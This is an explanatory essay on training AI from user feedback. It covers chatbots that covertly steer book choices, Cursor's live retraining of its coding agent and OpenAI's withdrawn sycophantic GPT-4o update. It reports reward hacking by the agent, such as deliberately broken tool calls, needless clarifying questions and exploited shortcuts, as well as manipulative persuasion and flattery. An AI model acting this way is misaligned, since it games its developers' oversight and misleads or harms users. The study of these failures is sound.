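This test was easy in some ways, because Dong and colleagues had discarded planted errors that an expert would need outside knowledge to recognise, and users often encounter such errors. One biology video, for example, placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. The AI flagged the mistake, but all twelve experts had accepted the explanation when they scored the video on their own, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge it. However, the experts' scores agreed only moderately,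 so some of the errors they "missed" may reflect real disagreement about what score a video deserved. The 44% figure is also rough, because it comes from only twelve experts and 26 errors.

The experts could revise their own scores after seeing the AI's, and did so in 21% of cases where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. An expert who rejects a bad score has no reason to change her own, so the small difference is not due to carelessness. But a developer who collected only the revisions could hardly tell the AI's good scores from its bad ones. The useful information was in the agreement ratings, which the experts gave because the researchers asked for one every time. Teachers who leave an AI's grade uncorrected give a developer even less information.

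### Steering by emphasis

The errors described so far were false answers or wrong scores, which someone with the right knowledge could identify. An assistant can also mislead people by what it praises and what it doesn't mention.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be sponsored, and didn't tell most participants. When people used an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first, 22.4% chose a sponsored book, which is close to chance. When they used a chatbot instructed to promote those books, 61.2% did.

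| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and concealed its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

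The last column is an accuracy score that counts anyone who noticed no bias as zero, which was most people. Only 22.3% of those who used the openly promoting chatbot reported any bias, and 14.6% of those who used the concealing one. People who did notice bias were fairly good at identifying the sponsored books. About 80% of the books they named in the first group were sponsored, and 68% in the second.

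The chatbots embellished their descriptions of the sponsored books but rarely made anything up. They also attached caveats to the other books and described them briefly and flatly. Salvi and colleagues found that these two features predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. A reader could check every word of a dull description and find nothing false. To see the slant, she would have to know how the chatbot would have described the same book if it had been sponsored.

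User ratings would not have exposed the promotion either. Participants rated every version of the chatbot, including those that steered them, above the search page for satisfaction. This does not mean people enjoyed the steering, because the neutral chatbot also scored higher than the search page. But a developer who chose between search and chat by satisfaction would have chosen the chat even with the hidden promotion.

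Afterwards, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. In the groups that a chatbot had actively steered, the share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points. So a few people minded once they knew, but most still kept their book. This is only limited reassurance, because a novel sponsored at random may still be good. The same technique could do more harm if applied to a loan or a medicine, though Salvi and colleagues did not test whether it would work there.

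The warning and labels reduced sponsored choices by less than six points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People may have noticed the label without recognizing the chatbot's descriptions as sales talk. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), however, found that in conversations about policy, disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive. About 79% of people who saw the disclosure remembered it afterwards. Disclosure can therefore give users some of the evidence they lack, but only if the company admits what its chatbot is for.

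Writing assistants can steer people even less visibly, because the user ends up as the author of the text. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social questions, some with autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. The questions included the death penalty and whether felons should vote, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants' views moved towards the AI's position in what they wrote and in a survey afterwards, and most were unaware of the bias. A user who has come to agree with a suggestion will not mark it as wrong. If millions of people use the same slanted assistant, public opinion could shift without any of them seeing a reason to complain.

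### Why errors get through

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid with too little scrutiny, sometimes even following its advice against contrary evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on such aids when someone held them accountable for accuracy. The ten-cent payments had a similar effect. This suggests that people in the film experiments could have done better, and that the AI reduced their willingness to think more than it reduced their ability to.

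People may also take fluent writing for accurate writing. Marcoccia and colleagues favour this explanation, though their experiments cannot separate it from simple trust in the AI or the convenience of having an answer ready. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes a sharper comparison. In one of its experiments, 420 students answered questions about science, logic and probability. The researchers then had an AI give each student a wrong answer to a question the student had got right, with an average confidence of 95%. When the AI only stated its answer, 17% of the students switched to it, compared with 42% when it could argue its case in a conversation of up to five minutes. The difference came from the conversation, though it is hard to say how much was due to fluency and how much to the arguments themselves.

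An AI that reports high confidence adds to the problem. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), only 26% of the people who worked with an overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence. People who worked with the overconfident AI relied on it wrongly 41% of the time, compared with 28% for people whose AI reported its confidence accurately.

People notice some AI errors more easily than others. Jones and colleagues examined the first question in two of their experiments. When students were confident and the AI disagreed with them, it persuaded them 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the questions where students were least sure of themselves, the AI was no more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. Users can therefore catch some errors in subjects they know, but they mostly consult an assistant about things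 they do not know.

### Why better models can lower the detection rate

Suppose a model makes 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones in every 10,000 answers. Users catch 70% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. The developer trains the model on their corrections, which removes 90% of the obvious errors. The subtle ones remain because few people reported them.

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors caught | Detection rate |
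|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 20 | 58 | 58% |
| After training | 8 | 20 | 7.6 | 27% |

The detection rate has halved, although every user is as careful as before. Users are still better off, since they now miss about 20 errors instead of 42. But most of the remaining errors are of a kind that users rarely correct, so further training on corrections will achieve less.

In practice users are unlikely to stay as careful. In May 2026, Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raised the possibility that people will stop checking facts once AI is accurate often enough, and Jones and colleagues have some evidence for this. In their experiment, an AI discussed four questions with each student and was either right on all four or wrong on all four. It then tried to talk the student out of a correct answer to another question. Only some students learned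 the correct answer after each question.

| The AI's record on four questions | Students who saw the correct answers | Students who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 67% | 38% |
| Wrong every time | 21% | 48% |

The percentages show how many of the students who had a conversation with the AI then gave up their own correct answer for its false one. Students who never saw the correct answers responded similarly to an adviser with a perfect record and one with a very poor record, as the difference between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. Students who saw the answers learned to distrust the bad adviser and trust the good one, and two-thirds of those with the good adviser gave up a correct answer when it was wrong. The groups were small, at roughly 40 to 60 people each. It was reasonable for students to put more trust in an adviser with a good record, but that trust also led them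 to accept its rare errors.

The rarity of errors may itself make them harder to notice. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. This tendency to miss more of something when it is rare is called the *prevalence effect*, and it occurs partly because people give up looking sooner.

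Reading a chatbot's answer differs from scanning a suitcase, so these figures can't be carried over, but the direction of the effect is still a reason to treat the 44% from the teaching videos as optimistic. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of the 120 scores that each expert saw, more than one in four. A good assistant makes errors far less often, and no one reminds its users to check.

Complaints also become less reliable as errors become rarer. Suppose users kept the experts' rates and objected to 44% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If a quarter of the answers were wrong, about 59% of the objections would be justified. If one answer in a hundred were wrong, only about 4% would be justified, because there would be far more right answers to object to. A developer who trained on these objections would mostly teach the model to change good answers.

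### When people do see an error

Users can still be put off by mistakes they see. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a prize of 50 cents if it drew the diagram they needed. The average bid was 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Whether the tool had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

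People bid less after watching more failures, but only slightly. If the success rate they had watched applied to their own attempts, the value of a try fell by 20 cents, from 45 cents after one failure to 25 cents after five. Their bids fell by six cents. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which may have given them other doubts about winning.

Anthis and colleagues made each failure obvious and summarised the failures before the bidding, so their experiment measures how people respond to errors they know about, not whether they find them. Participants responded by bidding less for the tool. Users of a commercial product who react this way may just use the assistant less, without telling the developer what went wrong.

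Even a user who does complain may not know what kind of fault she has found. In another of their experiments, Jones and colleagues gave students the correct answer after every question. Students whose AI had been wrong four times in a row rated it as often incorrect. When asked whether it had made honest errors or had instructions to mislead, they rated the two explanations almost equally, at 5.7 and 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. In fact, the researchers had told the model to argue for false answers, and it could have given correct ones. These students could have corrected every answer, but they would have corrected a deliberate deception in the same way as an ordinary mistake.

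## A coding assistant retrained on its users' reactions

Programming should suit learning from corrections better than most uses of AI. Developers can run the code an assistant writes, many of them could have written it themselves, and they have to deal with the consequences if it is bad. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, takes advantage of this by retraining its models on live use.

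Cursor started with Tab, a feature that suggests a developer's next change as they type. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the idea with a simple reward. A suggestion earns 0.75 if the developer accepts it and −0.25 if they reject it, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, a suggestion earns 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) on average, or *p* − 0.25. Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when the chance is above 25%. Using a more complicated version of this reward, Cursor trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions, and developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

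Under this reward, the model scores higher by showing nothing than by making a suggestion the user is unlikely to accept. Cursor wanted this because bad suggestions distract people. A similar incentive caused problems when the company began training an assistant that does whole tasks.

### A new version every five hours

Composer is Cursor's *agent*, a model that carries out requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani et al., 2026) describes how Cursor retrains it. Cursor records how developers react to the current version, turns the reactions into rewards and adjusts the model to earn more of them. It then tests the new version and releases it if nothing has got significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so developers may get several new versions in a day. Because the cycle is short, the feedback concerns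 the version Cursor is training or one very close to it.

Companies usually train coding models on simulated projects. Jackson and colleagues say a simulation can imitate the computer well, but not the person using it. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano also said a model can sometimes tell when an environment is fake, and then tries tricks to get a better reward.

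Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two ways Cursor judges whether its agent did a good job. The *keep rate* is the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the developer's next message. It treats a pasted error report as a reliable sign of failure, and moving on to the next feature as a strong sign of success. But moving on shows only that the developer has not yet noticed a fault that bothers them.

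Cursor tested the retraining by giving different versions of Composer 1.5 to different users. With the retrained version, the agent's edits persisted 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest: if they are relative changes, 10 dissatisfied replies in every 100 would become about 9.7. But a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day could accumulate many small gains. The first two figures measure the kind of reaction that Cursor trains on. Developers reacted better to the retrained version, but that is good evidence of better code only where they can judge the code's quality.

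### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer reads files and runs commands by making *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail.

Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes attempts at such tasks less likely. Cursor threw away examples with broken calls, so a broken call earned no penalty. Over many rounds, the model therefore made more broken calls, even though they never help anyone. AI Beat's *The agent learns to dodge* (2026) points out that this can happen without the model knowing that it is gaming the system. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping the broken calls and counting them as failures.

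A developer could have seen that these tasks had failed and complained, but the complaint could not have influenced training because the examples were discarded. Of the five conditions for a correction to work, only the last was certain to fail.

In the second hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so a risky edit could earn a penalty, while a question could not. Asking is the right thing to do when a request is ambiguous, but a good reward would make it less attractive than editing once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues say that a quirk in their reward prevented this, and that without a fix the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

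Cursor's monitoring caught this hack, and the company changed the reward. A developer who gets one unnecessary question may think the assistant is being careful, and the pattern shows up clearly only when someone counts edits across many conversations. AI Beat suggests that users would have found the model cautious and annoying, but if they did, their annoyance was not enough to reverse the training.

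### Do real users make cheating harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since a flaw anywhere between data collection and the final reward can raise its score. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing outside the benchmark reveals the problem. Real users are less forgiving because they want to get their work done. If the reward truly captures what users want, they write, then raising it produces a better model by definition. Cursor can treat each attempted hack as a bug report and use it to improve the reward.

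Reward hacking happens where the reward fails to capture what users want. In both of Cursor's examples, the model exploited such a failure while working for real users. Someone at Cursor still had to recognise the second hack as a bug before it could serve as a bug report.

Simulations can also have outside checks. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an exercise in which an agent deletes a feature from a working project and Composer has to rebuild it. In one case, Composer found a leftover cache file and used it to work out how the program had called a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a third-party API. Cursor found these shortcuts with AI monitoring tools, without any users.

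Real users provide some protection. If a hack leaves them with broken code, they will delete it or complain, and the reward will fall. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so a hack that keeps the developer satisfied for that hour can raise the reward. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because developers will then judge a complete result. That would help catch faults that are visible when the work is finished, but not those that take months to appear.

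### What one follow-up message can teach

A reward for a whole task may show that something went wrong without showing where. A typed correction often does show where, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to extract that information.

In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The method shows the same model the question again, this time with the complaint, and calculates how likely the model would now be to produce each *token* (a word or piece of a word) of its original answer. For each token, the training signal is

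log(probability with the complaint ÷ probability without it)

Suppose the model originally gave a comma a 60% chance of following "YES", but gives it only a 3% chance once the user's complaint is in its context. The signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3, so training makes the comma much less likely. If the chance of "YES" rises from 50% to 55%, the signal is about +0.1, and training makes it slightly more likely. The model learns to keep "YES" and drop the rest, although nobody has written a better response or scored the original.

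If a user asks for an email and then changes the subject, say by asking what 27 times 4 is, the new question barely changes the probabilities of the words in the email, so the model learns almost nothing from it. This method treats a change of subject more cautiously than Cursor does, though Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it occasionally reinforced the earlier answer slightly.

The researchers trained four small models on 14,000 real conversations from a collection chosen for its signs of user feedback. One of them, Qwen3-8B, improved from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following explicit instructions, and on four other measures. When the training used a random sample of conversations instead, the gains were smaller, and the model's score on hard maths and coding questions fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

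Under idealised assumptions, the method trains the model to do what the user who replied wants. That is useful when the user wants a one-word answer, but some users want flattery or help with something harmful. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users' follow-up messages could reward evasive or misleading answers, and that their method cannot by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback.

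But the correction does not have to come from a user. Cursor used a similar technique to train Composer 2.5, with its own hints. When the model tried to use a nonexistent tool, Cursor inserted a reminder listing the available tools and trained the model towards the choices it made with the reminder. Someone who knew about a fault that users miss could write a hint about that too.

### The dispute over noise

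Don-Yehiya and colleagues make the strongest case that users give models information the models lack. They took 1,000 complaints from real conversations and had models revise the answers with or without the complaint. A large model resolved the complaint 89% of the time with it and 70% without it. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%.

In the test with planted errors, even a vague complaint that the answer was wrong raised the small model's success rate from 49% to 60% and the large model's from 86% to 90%. This suggests that a thumbs-down could be useful too, as long as the answer really is wrong. In the real conversations, though, a revision counted as a success if it did what the user asked, whether or not the user was right.

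As with the planted errors, an AI judge often failed to recognise the better answer. The judge compared revisions written with and without the user's complaint, and could declare a tie. When only the revision written with the complaint had resolved it, the judge chose that revision in 34% of the large model's cases and 54% of the small model's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models are worse at judging corrections to errors they cannot fix alone, and that the judge tended to favour improvements in style. A developer who relied on such a judge might conclude that users' corrections were worthless and stop collecting them.

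Liu and colleagues had reached a less favourable view of user feedback. They had a stronger model rewrite answers that users had complained about, either using the complaint or starting again from the original request, and then trained smaller models on the rewrites. Using the complaint gave better results in three of four comparisons on a benchmark of short questions, but worse results in all four on a benchmark of longer and harder questions.

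Don-Yehiya and colleagues blame biased AI judges for findings like these. That is plausible for another of Liu and colleagues' results, in which a reward model compared the rewrites directly. It chose the rewrite based on the complaint 48% of the time when it was given the complaint, but only 19% when it was given only the original request. The explanation is less convincing for the training results, which an AI judge also graded, because the trained models were answering new questions and there was no complaint for the judge to overlook. Liu and colleagues suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess at unspoken wishes, which does harm when the request is already precise.

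Both findings can be right, because a correction may be very helpful for one answer and still be a poor guide to others. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), Li, Pan and colleagues try to separate feedback that applies generally from feedback that doesn't by splitting each message into parts. The model learns a part as a general habit if every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, as with the correction of a false fact. A request to explain something with a kitchen analogy suits only some situations, so a second component learns when to apply it. The method learns nothing from a request for an unrelated poem. With this sorting, user feedback looks like a good source of information about the faults users mention.

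### What kept code can hide

A developer who edits an assistant's code provides more information than one who complains. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that an edit supplies a text to imitate and evidence that the user prefers it to the original. It also supplies a penalty based on how much the user changed, and an answer left alone has a penalty of zero. They expect edits to be reasonably good because users need the result themselves.

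Their theory assumes that users are more likely to turn a worse answer into a better one than the reverse, and that they have some chance of turning any starting answer into the best one. Neither assumption holds for a fault that developers never notice.

Suppose Composer writes a web page that shows customers their invoices. A safe version checks that each invoice belongs to the customer who asks for it, and an unsafe version doesn't. Both versions work when the developer tries the page with their own account. If the check occasionally causes a login problem during testing, developers might keep the safe version 95% of the time and the unsafe one 97%. Training on the keep rate would then favour the unsafe version. This would put the customers at risk, who are third parties and never see the code.

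In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that developers keep code with problems. They compared 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that did not. They estimated that adopters added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month as they would have without Cursor, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from static analysis, which looks for likely faults without running the code, rose by 30%, and code complexity rose by 41%. Both increases lasted, and the accumulated problems later slowed the projects down.

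Some of the extra warnings probably came from the amount of new code, and a warning does not always indicate a real fault. But complexity rose even after He and colleagues accounted for how fast the projects were growing. These results show that code can stay in a project while making it harder to maintain, which a high keep rate would not reveal. They do not show that retraining on live use made code worse, because the projects adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, before the company released its Composer model.

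Developers may have overlooked these problems, or seen them and decided they could wait. A survey by Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, suggests that many know the risk. According to a sponsor's notice in *How Cursor Shipped its Coding Agent to Production*, 96% of more than 1,100 developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, and 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Yet only 48% always checked AI-written code before adding it to a project. Sonar benefits from such worries, but Kelley and colleagues found a similar gap between distrust and checking among the general public.

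The evidence on security is less clear. He and colleagues cite controlled experiments with mixed results on whether AI help makes developers' code more or less secure. They also cite a study in which projects accepted 83.8% of 567 contributions written with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but note that acceptance does not show whether quality holds up over months.

False claims of finished work are also hard to catch this way. Suppose an agent says it tested every case but skipped one. If that case crashes the program immediately, the developer will paste in the error message, and Cursor will count a failure. But if the case comes up only once a month, the developer will probably have moved on to the next feature before seeing the error, and Cursor will count a success. The developer is in the same position as the user in Lang and colleagues' model, who has to judge an installation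 from an incomplete log.

Cursor now sells tools that look for faults after the agent has written the code. In *Bots for the last mile* (2026), Lalkaka introduces one that monitors how each change performs after release, and says that bad changes most often go unnoticed because the program isn't set up to record their effects. Another, Security Reviewer, looks for vulnerabilities and explains how an attacker could exploit each one, which gives developers something to check. Developers accept 60–70% of its comments, up from 45–50%. The acceptance rate indicates how useful they find its warnings, but it doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities both the tool and the developer missed.

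## The ChatGPT update that users liked and OpenAI withdrew

Cursor's users can run the code they are judging, but someone who asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job can't test the advice that way, and may press thumbs-up because the answer was encouraging. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on such ratings, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic.

OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was short and attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with a fuller history. The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. To reduce the harm quickly, it changed the *system prompt*, the standing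 instructions a model receives before each conversation, late that night. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trouble went beyond compliments. By OpenAI's description, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

### How thumbs became part of the reward

OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal helps determine how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and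 gave it newer data.

Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Neither account gives the weights, but invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a fair answer scores 0.3 higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and 0.5 lower on signals that favour agreeable answers. If the agreeable signals make up 20% of the total, the fair answer leads by 0.14. Suppose two changes each add ten percentage points to that share. With either change alone, the fair answer still leads by 0.06, so a developer who tested them separately would find nothing wrong. With both, the flattering answer leads by 0.02, and training starts to favour flattery.

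OpenAI called this an early assessment and said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), however, reports that the teams investigating the update blamed the heavy weight given to exchanges that users had liked. The article drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Neither of OpenAI's own accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have shown how much of the flattery that signal caused.

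It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post with the same title as OpenAI's, Willison (2025) was surprised that the company had apparently only just begun to use the ratings this way after collecting them for a couple of years. But in its first account, OpenAI describes the ratings as an ordinary part of how it teaches its models, so they may have influenced earlier versions in some other way.

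### What the checks found

OpenAI had put the update through its usual checks before release.

| Check | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Answers to prepared questions on maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| Expert testing | Conversations between the model and experienced staff | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
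| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users liked it |
| Sycophancy test | Nothing, because the release process did not include one | None |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI narrowed many candidate versions down to the few that scored highest for intelligence and safety. It then ran an *A/B test*, which gives different versions to different users and compares their reactions. Users preferred the answers from a version that staff called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

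The A/B test and safety evaluations were less reassuring than they seemed. The A/B test counted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter users could do well in both training and testing. The safety evaluations focused on people trying to misuse the model, but this model could harm well-meaning users by pleasing them.

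The expert testers were the only independent source of doubt, and the accounts differ on how clearly they expressed it. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had set up an internal Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

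OpenAI released the update, which had good scores, even though some testers disliked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison thinks the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated tests and A/B results over its testers. That is fair in hindsight, though OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out fine. Its lack of a test for sycophancy is harder to excuse, because its own rules already discouraged sycophancy and its competitor Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, had been testing for it since 2022.

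### Why the pattern became plain in public

The users in the A/B test liked HH, but ChatGPT's most vocal users complained immediately after its release. When one mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot answered that the idea had potential.

OpenAI doesn't explain why the reaction changed, but it was probably partly because people could now compare conversations. Suppose ten people each describe a business idea, only one of the ideas is good, and the chatbot calls all ten brilliant. Nine people get a wrong answer, but each sees only their own and has no particular reason to doubt it. Once they all post their answers side by side, anyone can see that the praise has nothing to do with the quality of the idea. The readers steered towards sponsored books had no such comparison.

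The question about the cafe was also a test, because the person who asked it already knew the right answer, like a researcher who plants an error to see whether anyone catches it. People who sincerely want to know whether their plan is any good cannot run this test, because they don't already know the answer.

If one user in 100,000 would try such a test and post the result, a trial with 10,000 users would probably produce no posts, while the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week would produce about 5,000. An A/B test also averages reactions, so many slightly happier users can outweigh a few appalled ones, but in public the appalled ones attract attention. The complaints therefore do not show that most users disliked the update, and most may have liked it until OpenAI withdrew it.

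### Did user feedback cause the fault or expose it?

Both readings have some merit, because OpenAI used feedback in two ways. During training, a program turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into rewards, and nobody asked whether each thumbs-up was deserved. After the release, employees read complaints and could recognise flattery even when it had pleased the user. OpenAI argues that real-world use helps it spot subtle changes in tone and style that its tests miss, and the withdrawal of the update within days is good evidence for that.

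But users deserve only part of the credit. Some of OpenAI's testers had noticed the problem before the release, so the complaints mainly added pressure to act. Users were also reacting to a sudden change for the worse, and their complaints didn't remove the sycophancy that was already there. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, was sycophantic as well. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions, and it became the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

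Some of the earliest warnings had come as praise. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. A reward based on thumbs ratings would have counted these people as satisfied users, and only a reader who did not share their delight saw a problem.

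Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update lasted only a few days, so it cannot explain all of these cases. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations, but not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

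### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions and the A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, improve its other evaluations, invite volunteers to try some versions early, and announce even subtle updates, with their known limitations.

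In its first account, OpenAI had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help with advice that people come to regret, but that depends on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. HH had done well at bringing users back each day, so a company that treated continued use as a sign of satisfaction could have kept it. Testing with early volunteers is also limited, because they might like flattery as much as the A/B testers did.

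OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, describes training in which a sycophancy score for each answer served as a reward. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. OpenAI now also measured sycophancy in live use without relying on whether users were pleased. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones.

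A large fall in sycophancy is credible, but its exact size is uncertain. A model rewarded for low sycophancy scores may learn flattery that the grader misses, just as GPT-4o had learned to please its users. If the same kind of grader supplied the reward and judged the live answers, the figures could overstate the improvement, but the system card does not say whether it did. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* is also inconclusive, reporting that some users find ChatGPT as sycophantic as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

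Many users disliked the less sycophantic model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report complaints that GPT-5 was colder and that users felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* treats the release as evidence that even people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI also let customers choose a friendlier personality. Users who miss a warm tone are not necessarily asking for flattery, but a learner that treated every complaint as a correction might have brought back the flattery along with the warmth.

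OpenAI has since added tests for related harms. In October 2025 it introduced one for emotional reliance, alongside work with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports better results on emotional reliance among users under 18. OpenAI built these tests from hard cases in real use, so the scores can show whether a new model handles such cases better, but not how often they occur.

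### Flattery tests at Anthropic

Anthropic's sycophancy results depended heavily on the test. In December 2025, Anthropic described an audit in which one model plays a user through dozens of exchanges and another grades the conversation. Its three newest models scored 70–85% lower on sycophancy than an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.1. In a second test, the models had to continue old conversations in which Claude may already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in only 10% of them, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic had not filtered the conversations for bad answers, so some may have needed no change, but it still saw significant room for improvement.

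The company thinks the second test reflects a trade-off between warmth and candour. It had trained Haiku to push back more, which users could find excessive, and had reduced this tendency in Opus. Users could therefore rate a model lower for the habit that helped it recover.

By September 2026 the audit had grown to about 4,100 sessions per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) cautions that the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because they depend on which scenarios the company includes. But in April 2025, OpenAI had needed to compare its update with the previous version.

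Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured how often Claude was sycophantic in about 38,000 real conversations in which people asked for advice about their lives. An automated grader found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back against Claude and 9% when they did not. Claude may be more likely to give in under pressure, in which case a user's correction can make an honest answer worse.

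Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial training conversations about relationships. Claude produced two answers to each, and another copy of Claude graded both against the company's written principles. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when giving relationship guidance. Other parts of the training had also changed, so Anthropic doesn't attribute the improvement to these conversations alone.

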